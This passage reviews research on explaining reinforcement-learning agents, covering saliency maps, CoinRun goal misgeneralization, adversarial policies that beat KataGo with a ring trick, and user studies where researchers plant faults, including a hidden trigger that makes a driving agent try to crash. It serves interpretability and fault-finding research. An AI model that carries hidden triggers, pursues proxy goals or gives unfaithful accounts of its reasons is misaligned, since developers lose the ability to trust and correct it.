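In the normal game, the coin is always at the end of the level, so an agent earns as much by running to the end as by aiming for the coin. Hilton and colleagues' display marked the coin as a good sign for the agent, but that may not mean the agent was aiming for it.

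Langosco and colleagues separated the coin from the end of the level by putting it at a random place in each test level. Their agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end. They picked up the coin slightly more often than they would have if it had been invisible, so they may not have ignored it completely. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the agents much more likely to go for it.

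Researchers diagnosed the fault by moving the coin. jbkjr and Langosco (2021) then used Hilton and colleagues' tools to find out why the display had suggested otherwise, and reported the results in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*. On ordinary levels, the coin contributed to the agent's value estimate. When they moved the coin, it generally contributed nothing, and the estimate rose far more when the agent was about to reach the wall at the end. The feature that had picked out coins was also replaced by several that mixed coins with buzzsaws or coloured ground.

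Replying to the post, Hilton agreed that the agent is best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but he questioned part of the analysis. The network had trained on one version of CoinRun, and the levels with moved coins came from a slightly different one. Jbkjr and Langosco had also used the new levels both to choose the features and to measure their contributions, so they might have missed a weak coin feature. They could check this by choosing the features on ordinary levels and measuring them on the altered ones.

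An accurate display of the value estimate could still mislead people about the agent's goal, for two reasons. First, the policy, not the value estimate, chooses the moves, and Langosco and colleagues found that the policy had learned to move right while the value estimate depended on location. Second, coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. Hilton and colleagues pointed out that if the end of the level should raise the estimate by 2 percentage points, the network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both methods would give about the same estimates in ordinary levels, but very different ones once someone moved the coin.

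### Impossible predictions in a strategy game

Some agents plan by predicting what will happen after each possible move, and people can check these predictions against the rules of the game. In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021) checked the predictions of an agent that plays Tug of War, a two-player game they built with the StarCraft 2 engine. Every 30 seconds, each player buys buildings that produce soldiers in one of two lanes. The soldiers march on the enemy's bases, and the first player to destroy a base wins.

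At each turn the agent considers 20 of its own purchases against 10 of its opponent's, then 5 against 3 from each resulting position, which gives up to 3,000 possible futures one minute ahead. One neural network predicts each position, and another estimates the chance of winning from the final one. The agent picks the purchase with the best outcome, assuming the opponent makes its best reply. This tree of predictions is the actual calculation behind the move, so it is a faithful explanation, but its size makes it hard to follow.

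Five people who had built the game software or designed the agent spent about four hours examining trees from 13 games that the agent had lost. They learned to skip the early turns, when every option looked about equally good, and to look just before sudden drops in the predicted chance of winning. They found several predictions that no legal game could produce:

- A badly damaged base regained health, although damage in this game is permanent.
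- The number of soldiers in one lane changed when both players spent their money in the other.
- The opponent had soldiers of a type that it had no building to produce.
- The agent predicted the destruction of its own base, which ends the game, and then gave itself some chance of winning in the following turn.

Someone who saw only the agent's purchases could not have noticed any of this. The group then wrote a script to look for the first error in every tree from six of the lost games. In four of those games, shortly before the agent lost, it had predicted that a base's health would rise, sometimes by more than 10 per cent.

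This looks like a cause of the defeats, but Lam and colleagues don't report running the script on games that the agent won. If the same error turns up in two-thirds of those games too, it probably has little to do with losing. They could also have corrected the predicted health, rerun the search and checked whether the agent chose a different purchase. They recommend more training on positions with badly damaged bases but don't report retraining the agent, so the error is confirmed but we don't know how much it matters.

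### Faults found by playing against agents or altering their games

Researchers exposed a serious fault in a CoinRun agent by moving the coin, without explaining the agent's decisions. Blüml and colleagues also exposed faults without explanations by altering Atari games, across far more games than any of the case studies above covered.

KataGo is a freely available Go program that plays much better than human professionals. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a second program trained only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though it doesn't play Go well in general. It wins mainly by letting KataGo form a ring of connected stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo doesn't respond to the danger until it is too late, and loses all the stones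 in the ring at once.

The attacking program could use KataGo's network to predict its replies, but no person had to understand the network's inner workings or think of the ring in advance. The program found it through trial and error during training, and human experts then learned to use the same trick without a computer's help. Someone reading heat maps of KataGo's ordinary games would have had little chance of finding this weakness, because strong players don't normally create such a position.

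This kind of search needs a great many games and a clear measure of success. It shows that KataGo misjudges rings, but not what in the network is responsible. Further training against the attack did not remove the weakness. An explanation might help if it could show which part of the calculation goes wrong, since the developers already know which kind of position to examine.

### How often looking fails

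Researchers rarely count the agents they examined without finding a fault, so the published cases don't show how often a tool works. A tool that reveals a real fault in one agent out of 20 would produce about five cases if researchers tried it on 100 agents. A tool that reveals a real fault in half of all agents would also produce about five if they tried it on ten.

Researchers do publish some failures. Hilton and colleagues tried to generate pictures of what each part of their CoinRun network responds to, a technique that works well on image classifiers. Beyond the first layer they got only clouds of colour, and several remedies made no noticeable difference. Almost all the features they could interpret came from one of the network's five layers of filters. *Interpretability in Action* (2024), a study of an agent that plays Minecraft, cites their work as evidence that such techniques often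 fail on agents that play from images. It adds that isolating one behaviour is difficult in practice, because a researcher has to recreate the game situation and the actions that led up to it. Lam and colleagues warn that searching a tree is very difficult without a procedure for choosing where to look.

The case reports also don't show that plain testing would have been slower. For Ms. Pac-Man, a developer could have printed the reward at the moment a ghost caught the agent. For Tug of War, a developer could have written a script to check every prediction against the game's rules, which is roughly what the group eventually did for one rule.

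Pong is the best case for looking inside agents. The game has only three moving objects, so a tester who hid each in turn would have found the agent's dependence on the opponent in at most three tests. Researchers had been training agents on Pong since at least 2013, yet Delfosse and colleagues describe the fault as previously unknown when they reported it more than ten years later. Apparently nobody had a reason to run the test until a decision tree compared the two paddles. CoinRun instead supports testing behavior, since the display made the coin look like the agent's goal and moving the coin showed that it was not.

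In a fair comparison, two groups of developers would examine the same faulty agents for the same amount of time. Both groups could alter the game as they liked, but only one would have the explanations. None of these case studies included a group without explanations.

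## Testing whether an explanation is true of the agent

An explanation can sound sensible, or even lead a developer to a real fault, and still be wrong about how the agent chooses its moves. Researchers have rarely checked whether explanations based on saliency maps are true of the agent. Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps, spread across 11 of the papers. All 46 treated a bright area as something the agent was focusing on. Forty also proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

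In one of those three cases, researchers suspected from their maps that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they placed an extra pellet beside it. The agent went past without eating the pellet, as they would expect if it had memorised the route. Other claims are too vague to test. One was that an agent playing Seaquest had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues point out that it's unclear how anyone could show this to be false. The papers they found date from 2019 or earlier, so their survey isn't evidence about current practice.

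### Changing the game instead of the picture

The best-known claim about Breakout is that agents learn to open a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball at it. In the form that Atrey and colleagues recommend for testing, it has three parts:

- The bricks are salient.
- The agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel.
- It therefore moves the paddle so as to hit the ball towards the tunnel.

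A saliency map is direct evidence only for the first part. People usually infer the second part from the map and from watching the agent play.

Making a saliency map is already an intervention, but it changes only the picture. If a researcher blurs a brick, the brick is still in the game and the ball will still bounce off it. The network receives an image that the game could never draw, and its response may differ from its response to a wall with a brick missing. Atrey and colleagues instead used Toybox, a rewritten set of Atari games in which researchers can set every part of the game's state. They changed parts of the state, such as the positions of the bricks, and let the game draw the screen as usual.

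*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds a similar objection into its definition of a faithful explanation. The explanation must predict the effects of a chosen set of alterations, and the model must have been trained on alterations of that kind. By this standard, a blur-based map of an agent trained only on sharp frames isn't faithful, however well it predicts the effects of blurring.

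A test that changes the game's state can also change too much. If a researcher moves the player's character to see how the agent responds to one enemy, the character's distance from every other enemy changes too. A good test changes the state but preserves the concept being tested. For example, moving a whole wall sideways leaves the tunnel through it intact.

### The tunnel in Breakout

Atrey and colleagues trained agents to play Breakout and Amidar. They made saliency maps for each agent in three ways: by blurring parts of the screen, by computing gradients, and by covering whole objects with the background colour.

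If the Breakout agent had learned to identify tunnels, the bright patch on the saliency map should have followed the tunnel when the bricks moved. When the researchers shifted the wall sideways, the tunnel became less salient the further left it moved and more salient the further right it moved. Because the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the bright patch still did not reappear as expected. Even when they mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle together, the new map was not a mirror image of the old one.

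This undermines the inference that an agent has a general concept of tunnels because a tunnel is bright on the map. The agent may still aim at tunnels in the part of the wall where it usually digs them. The test also leaves the third part of the claim open, because it measured the maps and not where the agent sent the ball. An agent that aimed at every tunnel could still produce uneven maps, since blurring the same tunnel may change its action scores a lot when the ball is about to land and very little when the ball is far away.

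### The score and the enemies in Amidar

In Amidar, the score display was often as bright on the maps as the player's own character, possibly because the agent used the score to track where it was in a memorised route. The game is deterministic, so the same moves always lead to the same score at the same point.

Atrey and colleagues changed only the game's displayed score, in four ways. They ran each version 50 times and compared the first 1,000 steps with normal play. The table gives the correlation between the change in the agent's reward and the change in the saliency of the score display, measured with the maps made by covering objects.

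| Change to the displayed score | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 |
| Replaced with a random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 |
| Fixed at one number for the whole game | 0.041 |
| Started at 3,000 and lowered at every step | 0.119 |

The agent's reward fell by a different amount each time, usually because it died early, while the saliency map stayed about as bright. Even the highest correlation, 0.274, means that changes in saliency account for less than 8 per cent of the variation in reward. These figures are rough, partly because the researchers set saliency to zero once an agent died, which mixes the effect of dying with the effect on the map.

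Even so, the map correctly marked the display as important, since the agent played worse when only the display changed. Someone who used the map only to decide what to test would have found a real, rather surprising weakness. The test doesn't establish what the agent used the score for.

The last test concerned the enemies in Amidar, which seemed brighter on the saliency maps when they were close to the player. This suggested that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and avoid them. Atrey and colleagues first measured each enemy's saliency and its distance from the player over 1,000 frames of ordinary play. On the blur-based maps, all five enemies tended to be slightly brighter when they were closer, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. When the researchers moved enemies nearer to the player or farther away, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, with no consistent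 direction, so distance itself had little or no effect on brightness. Something else that varies during play, such as where on the board the encounters happen, could have produced the earlier weak pattern.

So an enemy appearing bright on the saliency map is not evidence that the agent is watching for nearby enemies. The researchers again measured saliency and not whether the agent dodged, so it may still be good at avoiding them.

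None of these tests directly refutes the earlier papers' claims about their own agents. Atrey and colleagues describe their choice of agent as arbitrary, because they were testing a way of reasoning. Agents that differ only in their random seed can learn to follow different cues, so an agent from another paper might have a more general concept of a tunnel. But that paper would need its own test to show this, because the saliency map can't.

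### Keeping only what matters to the chosen move

One response is that the maps were poor because the formula behind them was poor. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) makes this case with a chess position in which the engine Stockfish moves a bishop to b6, trapping Black's rook and queen. Older methods highlight the white queen, which has nothing to do with the tactic, because removing it makes White's prospects much worse whatever White plays. They also highlight a black pawn on c6, because removing it would make a different bishop move attractive.

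Their method, SARFA, removes one piece at a time and tries to keep only the effects that are specific to the chosen move. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the agent's predicted total reward for playing move $a$ in position $s$, let $\hat a$ be the move it chose, and let $s'$ be the position with a piece removed. SARFA first turns the predictions into shares with the softmax function, and measures how much the chosen move's share falls:

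$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

Next, it leaves out the chosen move and calculates the shares of the remaining moves among themselves, before and after the removal. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}$, measures how far these two sets of shares differ, and is zero if they are the same. SARFA converts it to a similarity $K$ between 0 and 1, then combines $K$ with $\Delta p$ by taking their harmonic mean, which is low whenever either number is low:

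$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

Suppose an agent's predictions for three moves are 2, 1 and 0, so it plays the first. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens when three different pieces disappear. The last column applies the formula of Greydanus and colleagues to the same predictions.

| Piece removed | New predictions | $\Delta p$ | $K$ | SARFA | Half the squared change |
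|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen, which helps every move equally | (0.5, −0.5, −1.5) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3.4 |
| Knight, which protects the chosen move | (0, 1, 0) | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 | 2.0 |
| Pawn, which blocks the third move | (2, 1, 3) | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 4.5 |

The older formula ranks the knight last, although the knight is the only piece that supports the chosen move. SARFA ranks the knight first and gives the queen a score of zero. It scores the pawn lower than the knight but still fairly high, so SARFA only partly removes effects on other moves.

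It is also debatable whether SARFA should remove features like the pawn. In this example, the agent would have played the third move if the pawn hadn't been there, so the pawn explains why it played the first move instead. SARFA's definition of relevance treats the pawn as a distraction, which makes sense for a person trying to understand the bishop tactic, but less so for a developer who wants to know every cause of the choice.

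To test the maps, Puri and colleagues took 100 chess puzzles, each with a single correct move, and asked three strong players to mark the pieces that mattered. Given one marked and one unmarked piece, SARFA ranked the marked piece higher about 92 per cent of the time. This result measures agreement with human experts, so a perfectly accurate map would score lower if Stockfish chose the right move for a reason the experts had missed. SARFA's maps also helped people solve puzzles, but that does not show that the maps match the engine's reasons either.

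Puri and colleagues acknowledge other limits. SARFA only removes pieces, so it can't show that an empty square was important. It also removes them one at a time and ignores how they depend on each other. If two rooks guard a square and either would be enough, removing one changes nothing, so SARFA highlights neither, even though the move depends on having at least one of them.

### Checking maps without human judges

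*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compared five methods, including SARFA and the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, without relying on people's opinions of what the maps should highlight. The comparison used four agents, which played Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, and 1,000 positions from each game.

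They first checked the maps by replacing the weights of the network's output layer with random numbers, then doing the same to each earlier layer in turn, making new maps at every stage. An agent with a random output layer no longer chooses moves for the reasons it learned. If its map looks much the same as before, the map can't be a good account of those reasons.

Most of the methods passed, but the blur method's maps changed little when Huber and colleagues randomised the output layer. They tried two modifications to find out why. Using black patches instead of blur made hardly any difference. Measuring only the change in the chosen action, instead of adding up the changes in all the actions, made the maps depend much more on the output layer, which supports Puri and colleagues' criticism of the older formula. Passing the check is a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on every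 layer and still highlight the wrong things.

The second check tests whether the brightest pixels have the most influence. Huber and colleagues covered the whole screen with either black or random noise, then uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2 per cent of the picture, starting with the brightest. At each step they measured the agent's overall prediction for the move it had originally chosen and that move's advantage, meaning how much better it was than the agent's other options. If the map is right, these values should rise quickly. For comparison, they also uncovered pixels in the order given by random maps.

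No method was best throughout. With black covering, SARFA had the highest advantage scores in three of the four games. In Pac-Man it scored 1.70 with black covering, compared with 0.06 for random maps, but −0.74 with noise, compared with −0.22 for random maps. With noise, random maps had a higher average than every method in Frostbite and Space Invaders, although the scores varied so much between positions that the small gaps mean little.

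The reason seems to be that SARFA made its maps in this test by covering parts of the picture with black. When Huber and colleagues made the maps with noise instead, SARFA did well on the noise test and fell to about the level of random maps on the black one. The maps show what the agent is sensitive to under one kind of alteration, which may not be the kind a researcher cares about. This is the practical drawback of altering pictures instead of games. A researcher can also make a method look good by testing it with the same alteration it uses.

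A more direct check would compare a map with the correct answer, but nobody knows the correct answer for a trained network. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) built a system where the answer is known. They recreated the Atari console so that gradient methods can run on it, and the recreated console's memory and screen exactly matched those of a standard emulator in all 64 games they tried. In Space Invaders, the joystick moves the player's cannon, but an ordinary gradient was zero everywhere, which would suggest that the joystick doesn't affect the screen. The gradient was zero because the console stores the cannon's position as a whole number, and gradients can't pass through a jump from one whole number to the next. After a correction for this, the gradient fell entirely on the cannon.

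The example proves that a gradient map can be completely wrong about a working system. It doesn't show how often this happens with agents, whose networks are mostly smooth. Maier and colleagues explain the console, not a player, and they say their system is not yet a benchmark for explanation methods.

### When saliency predicted what would break an agent

The evidence since Atrey and colleagues' tests is not all negative. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Beylier, Selder and colleagues added up the saliency on each kind of object over 50 screens, instead of interpreting single maps by eye. They studied Breakout agents trained with four algorithms, ten agents per algorithm. By the end of training, the DQN and QR-DQN agents had about 60 per cent of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20 per cent for the A2C and PPO agents.

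The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their score, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the wall and the score display, which covered a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of them. In the normal game, the QR-DQN agents had scored about as well as the A2C and PPO agents, so the problem did not show in their scores.

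In another experiment, Beylier and colleagues trained agents on versions of Pong with two balls, then gave them 100 trials in which they could reach only one. The agents mostly went for the ball with the higher saliency. They kept this preference when the balls swapped colours.

These are successful predictions about behaviour, which Atrey and colleagues found lacking. But the Breakout result compares algorithms that differ in many ways. DQN and QR-DQN both learn from a store of past experience. Beylier and colleagues think this partly explains the saliency on the bricks, but some other effect of that training could have made the agents fragile. The evidence would be more convincing if, among agents trained with the same algorithm, those with more saliency on the bricks lost more of their score. The experiment also tested whether the agents depended on the look of the bricks, a simpler claim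 than one about tunnelling. Still, the result suggests repeating the tunnel test with DQN agents, since Atrey and colleagues used an A2C agent, and A2C agents had little saliency on the bricks in this experiment.

### Explanations written by language models

A language model can turn a record of play into a readable account of what went wrong. But it may have read so much about a well-known game during training that it could give a plausible explanation without using the record. Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?* with GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2, which were released in 2024 and 2025.

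The researchers collected 47 failures by an agent in Frozen Lake, where the player crosses a grid of slippery ice with holes in it, and 44 in Lunar Lander, where the player fires engines to land a spacecraft. For each Lunar Lander failure, the language model received the last 50 steps, with the spacecraft's position, speed and angle as numbers, and had to explain why the landing failed. The researchers then disguised the game by removing its name and reversing the order of the numbers. This should make the model's explanations worse if it relies on prior knowledge of Lunar Lander, but have little effect if it uses the recorded steps.

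Explanations from GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 became less correct when the game was disguised, while those from DeepSeek-R1 became more correct. The GPT-5 and Llama explanations still scored at least as well as before on measures such as helpfulness and coherence, so a reader who judged them by how helpful they seemed would not have noticed the loss of accuracy.

The differences were modest, and memory isn't the only possible cause. Removing a game's name also removes useful information about what the player is trying to do. But the disguise was mild enough that a model might have recognised Lunar Lander anyway. GPT-5 also graded all the explanations, including its own, against explanations written by people. One of the researchers reviewed the grades and found them mostly reliable, but no second person checked them independently.

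A more basic problem is that the language models were given only the agent's play, not its network. "The spacecraft was tilting and came down too fast" may be a correct explanation of a crash, but it doesn't explain why the agent fired the wrong engine. A language model given only a record of ordinary play can't tell the coin-follower from the lamp-follower, and neither can a person. The study's measure of correctness can't detect this problem because it compares the models' explanations with human ones, which describe the same visible events.

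If the agent is itself a language model that writes down its reasons before acting, researchers can test whether those reasons affect the action. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes tests of a model that decides whether to intervene, in which researchers cut the reasoning short or replace it with neutral filler and see whether the decision changes. If the decision stays the same after filler, the content of the reasons probably didn't determine it. Researchers also use probes to compare the type of intervention named in the text with the type represented inside the network. A typical Atari agent writes nothing before it moves, so any written account of its reasons comes from outside the agent, and researchers have to test that account by changing the game.

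## Experiments in which people look for a planted fault

Even a faithful explanation does not help a developer who misreads it. To test whether people can use explanations to find faults, researchers plant a fault in an agent. They usually also train a second agent without the fault and ask people which of the two is faulty, first after they watch both agents play and again after they see explanations.

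The fault has to be hard to notice in ordinary play, or participants could find it without the explanation. The faulty agent must also score about as well as the sound one, since a low score would show which agent is faulty. Someone who guesses between two agents will be right half the time, so in a good experiment participants also describe what is wrong with the faulty one. Participants know there is a fault to find, which makes their task easier than that of a developer who has no reason to suspect a high-scoring agent.

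### The answer at the top of the screen

Greydanus and colleagues planted their fault by adding "hint pixels" to the top of each frame in three Atari games. They trained agents to predict a strong expert agent's next action from the frame, by imitation rather than reinforcement learning. The faulty agents saw hint pixels that marked the expert's most likely action, so they could read the hint and ignore the game. The hint pixels had random values for the sound agents, which had to learn from the game itself. After 3 million frames of training, all the agents scored at least as well as the human baselines, and the researchers couldn't tell the two kinds apart by watching them.

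Saliency maps showed a clear difference in all three games, but this is about the easiest fault for them to reveal. The hint occupies its own part of the screen, and a sound agent has no reason to respond to it, so a bright patch there has only one sensible interpretation, unlike one on the opponent's paddle in Pong.

The researchers then showed 31 students videos of a faulty and a sound Breakout agent and asked which had the more robust strategy. Eleven students (35.5 per cent) chose the sound agent, 15 chose the faulty one and five couldn't tell. After the students watched the same videos with saliency maps, 18 (58.1 per cent) chose the sound agent, eight chose the faulty one and five couldn't tell. With the maps, 21 students said that the faulty agent mainly used the hint pixels, so at least three noticed this but didn't conclude that the other agent was more robust.

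Every student saw the plain videos first, and no group saw them twice. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from seeing the agents a second time, or from being asked again, since repeating a question after showing people something new suggests that they should change their answer. The sample is also small. With 31 people, a result of 58.1 per cent is compatible with a true rate from about 41 to 74 per cent.

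### An agent that can't see its own ship

Olson and colleagues ran a larger experiment with a less obvious fault. They used counterfactual states, which are game screens redrawn so that the agent chooses a different action.

Several networks, trained on 25 million steps of the agent's play, produce these screens. An encoder compresses the current screen into 16 numbers. A second network is trained to predict the agent's action probabilities from those numbers, while the encoder is trained to make this impossible. The 16 numbers should therefore keep the general look of the screen but lose whatever the agent uses to choose its action. A generator then learns to redraw the screen from the 16 numbers and the agent's action probabilities. It has to infer the missing information from the probabilities, so if it receives different probabilities, it should change only the parts of the screen that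 matter to the agent's choice.

The new probabilities have to be ones that the agent might really produce, or the picture may look nothing like the game. To find them, the researchers start from the 256 numbers in the agent's last hidden layer, $A(s)$, for the screen $s$. Another network, $E_w$, compresses these to 128 numbers, and its partner, $D_w$, expands them again. The method looks for the nearest compressed point $z^*$ at which the agent would choose the new action $a'$:

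$$\min_{z^*} \lVert E_w(A(s)) - z^* \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_a \pi(D_w(z^*), a) = a'$$

Here $\pi(\cdot, a)$ is the probability that the agent gives to action $a$. In practice, the researchers turn the condition into a penalty and search in small steps. The generator then redraws the screen using the probabilities at the point they find. In a separate test, 30 people rated how realistic redrawn and real screens looked on a scale from 1 to 6. The redrawn screens averaged 4.00 and the real ones 4.97.

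Planting a suitable fault in Space Invaders took several attempts. When the researchers hid half the screen from an agent, it played only in the half it could see. When they hid the bullets, it spent most of the game under the barriers, behavior that people would notice. Hiding the barriers made no difference, because the agent learned where they were. Finally, they hid the agent's own ship. After much longer training than usual, this agent scored almost as well as a normal one.

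Sixty people who were not machine learning experts took part, in two groups of 30. They played the game for five minutes, watched one full game by each agent, and said which agent had a malfunction and whether it was blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. They then studied ten explanations for each agent and noted which objects each agent seemed to focus on. One group's explanations were redrawn screens. The other group's were real frames from the agent's past play, chosen as the nearest ones in which it had taken a different action. Both groups also saw highlights of what had changed. After seeing a chart of their own notes, the participants answered the original questions again.

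| Answer | Redrawn screens: before | Redrawn screens: after | Real frames: before | Real frames: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the faulty agent | 17 | 27 | 19 | 14 |
| Chose the sound agent | 10 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Couldn't tell | 3 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Named the exact fault | 0 | 18 | 0 | 5 |

Among people shown redrawn screens, the share who found the faulty agent rose from 57 to 90 per cent. Among those shown real frames, it fell from 63 to 47 per cent. Rachum and colleagues mention only the rise in their summary of the study. Olson and colleagues state at one point that both kinds of explanation significantly helped people find the faulty agent, but their own counts contradict this for the real frames. They also conclude that giving no explanation is better than giving a bad one. That may be right, but the fall could easily be chance (p = 0.14).

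The real frames were often a poor match. Even with 25 million steps to choose from, the nearest frame might contain extra aliens or come from just after the game had reset. Sometimes the ship was in a different place, which hid the fault people were looking for.

The comparison between the groups is better evidence than the rise from 57 to 90 per cent. Both groups answered the questions twice and used the same chart, so repetition can't explain why 27 people succeeded in one group and only 14 in the other. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the difference in naming the exact fault, since random answers to both questions would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. But no group answered twice without any explanation, so it isn't clear how much the redrawn screens improved on thinking about the question again.

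The fault also may not have been completely hidden. Before seeing any explanation, 36 of the 55 people who gave a definite answer chose the right agent, more than guessing would usually produce. To make the faulty agent's redrawn screens change more visibly, the researchers also set a weight in its generator to 100, compared with 50 for most of their other agents. Some of the contrast people saw may therefore have come from this setting.

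### Inaccurate pictures that still revealed the fault

This training method does not check that a redrawn screen would make the agent choose the new action. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) tested this in *GANterfactual-RL* by feeding redrawn screens back into the same two Space Invaders agents. The screens produced the intended action only 18 per cent of the time for the normal agent and 17 per cent for the faulty one. The agents had six actions, so if the intended actions were evenly spread, screens unrelated to them would succeed about 17 per cent of the time.

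Yet people who saw such pictures found the fault, probably because the generator never moved the ship in the faulty agent's pictures but often changed other objects. Someone who noticed this could correctly infer that the agent could not see its ship, even if almost every picture showed a change that would not actually make the agent move right. This method can help people find an object that the agent ignores, but not learn how the agent responds to the objects it does see.

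Huber and colleagues designed a more direct method, which groups game screens by the action the agent takes, such as moving left or right. A generator learns to convert a screen from one group to another, much as one might turn a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra. Training penalises the generator if the new screen looks unlike the game, if a second network doesn't assign it to the intended action, or if converting it back fails to recover the original. The normal agent took the intended action on 70 per cent of the generated screens, and the faulty agent on 53 per cent. The researchers say that their screens would be similarly effective for identifying the faulty agent, since they also leave its ship unchanged, but they did not test this with people.

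Instead, they tested whether people could work out the strategies of three sound Pac-Man agents that had learned from different rewards. One learned from the game's normal rewards, which make it worth chasing ghosts when they turn blue. Another earned points only for power pills, and the third earned a point for every step it survived. People saw five positions from each agent's play and chose up to two objects they thought mattered most to its strategy. They scored a point for each agent if they picked the right object and no wrong ones.

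People averaged 0.8 out of three points with no explanation, 1.18 with pictures made by the older method and 1.65 with the new pictures. The improvement from 0.8 to 1.65 is statistically significant, but the groups may not be comparable. The researchers recruited 30 people for each group and then excluded those who rushed, wrote nonsense or never looked at the explanations, which left 30 people with no explanation, 28 with the older pictures and 23 with the new ones. Only people with explanations could be excluded for ignoring them, so the highest-scoring group had also lost more inattentive participants than the others.

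Neither kind of picture helped people choose an agent to play for them that would score more points or survive longer. To make that choice, people need to know how many points a ghost is worth as well as whether an agent chases ghosts. People who saw no pictures understood the agents less well than those who saw the older kind, but were more satisfied.

### Choosing which moments to show

An explanation made entirely of real play can mislead people if it leaves out important moments. Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with Frogger, in which the player guides a frog across a busy road and a river. They varied the agents' goals and what the agents could perceive, so each was weak in some part of the game. They then showed people short video summaries of the agents' play and asked what each agent could and couldn't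 do.

Their program records the agent's experience, including how often it visits each position, how certain it is of its action there and how its value estimate changes. The program can then select clips of common or rare positions, confident or uncertain choices, and high or low points in the value estimate. It can also show a sequence in which the agent gets past an obstacle and reaches a goal.

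People formed wrong expectations when they saw only an agent's good moments or only its bad ones. Clips of both common and rare positions gave people a better idea of the agent's general ability. The agents' weaknesses could be found by watching them play, without an explanation of the network. The difficulty was choosing a few clips from a long record.

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Avni and Amir, 2023) lets the viewer choose which clips of an agent to watch. The tool searches recordings of an agent that drives a car on a simulated motorway. Using drop-down menus, the viewer describes how a clip should start and end and what should change or stay the same in between. For example, she can ask for clips in which the agent's car starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4.

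The researchers planted a fault by combining two agents. The first drives normally until a trigger event, such as entering a particular lane below another car, and then the second takes over. In one version, the second agent tries to hit other cars. Thirteen people who had taken a course in AI or machine learning looked for the trigger. Eight used ASQ-IT, and five watched clips selected by HIGHLIGHTS, which picks moments where the choice of action matters most.

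In the main task, participants knew that something made the agent start trying to crash. They watched two clips of this happening, guessed the trigger and then checked their guess with their tool, either ASQ-IT or HIGHLIGHTS. Six of the eight ASQ-IT users changed their guess, and four of those six got closer to the right answer. Only one HIGHLIGHTS user changed her guess, and it got worse. Three of the five HIGHLIGHTS users rejected the correct trigger in favour of a vaguer one.

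The groups are small, so this is only a promising sign, and Amitai and colleagues report no significance tests. One of the researchers sat with every participant and encouraged them to think aloud. Rachum and colleagues point out that the HIGHLIGHTS users' first guesses were more often correct, so the ASQ-IT users had more room to improve.

ASQ-IT also can't help people find a fault if the agent never encounters the trigger during recording, because there is no clip to show.

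### More confident but no better at preventing crashes

*ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) also used a driving simulator, but it studied crashes that a trained agent caused without a planted fault. The method takes the five actions before a crash and searches for a similar sequence that would have avoided it. It favours sequences that change few actions, change them late and still work if the other cars behave differently. For example, an explanation might show that the agent would have avoided the crash by slowing down two steps earlier. The method found at least one such sequence for 89 per cent of 247 crashes.

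Sixty people then studied ten crashes with explanations. Both groups saw which action to change, but only one also saw what the agent should have done instead. Next, both groups looked at nine new crashes without explanations. For each one, they had to identify the action to change and say how to prevent the crash. Gajcin and Dusparic chose test crashes that had only one correct answer.

| Result | Shown the alternative action | Shown only which action to change |
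|---|---|---|
| Identified the action to change | 42.59% | 42.22% |
| Prevented the crash | 17.03% | 18.5% |

If each group had 30 people, the difference in the first row is one answer out of 270. Fuller explanations therefore made no measurable difference to what people learned, and most people in both groups couldn't prevent the crashes. This test was harder than the Space Invaders one because people had to apply what they had learned to new cases without help. Since both groups had some explanation, the experiment doesn't show whether either kind was better than none.

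The people who had seen the alternative actions were more confident that they understood the agent (p = 0.034) and rated their explanations as more useful. Gajcin and Dusparic call the false confidence worrying, but their evidence for it is weak. They compared the groups on eight ratings, which makes a chance difference more likely. A common correction for multiple comparisons would require a p-value of about 0.006, and none of the eight ratings reaches it. The experiment is better evidence that satisfaction ratings are a poor substitute for testing understanding, because the people who gave higher ratings performed no better.

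### Scoring explanations by repair

Experiments with people are slow, and each of these used its own agents, faults and questions, so their results don't show which kind of explanation works best. In EvalXRL, the benchmark that Rachum and colleagues proposed in August 2026, a coding agent would repair the same broken agents with the help of different explanation methods. If $P$ is an agent's performance at its task, the repair score is

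$$\text{score} = \frac{P_{\text{repaired}} - P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{sound}} - P_{\text{broken}}}$$

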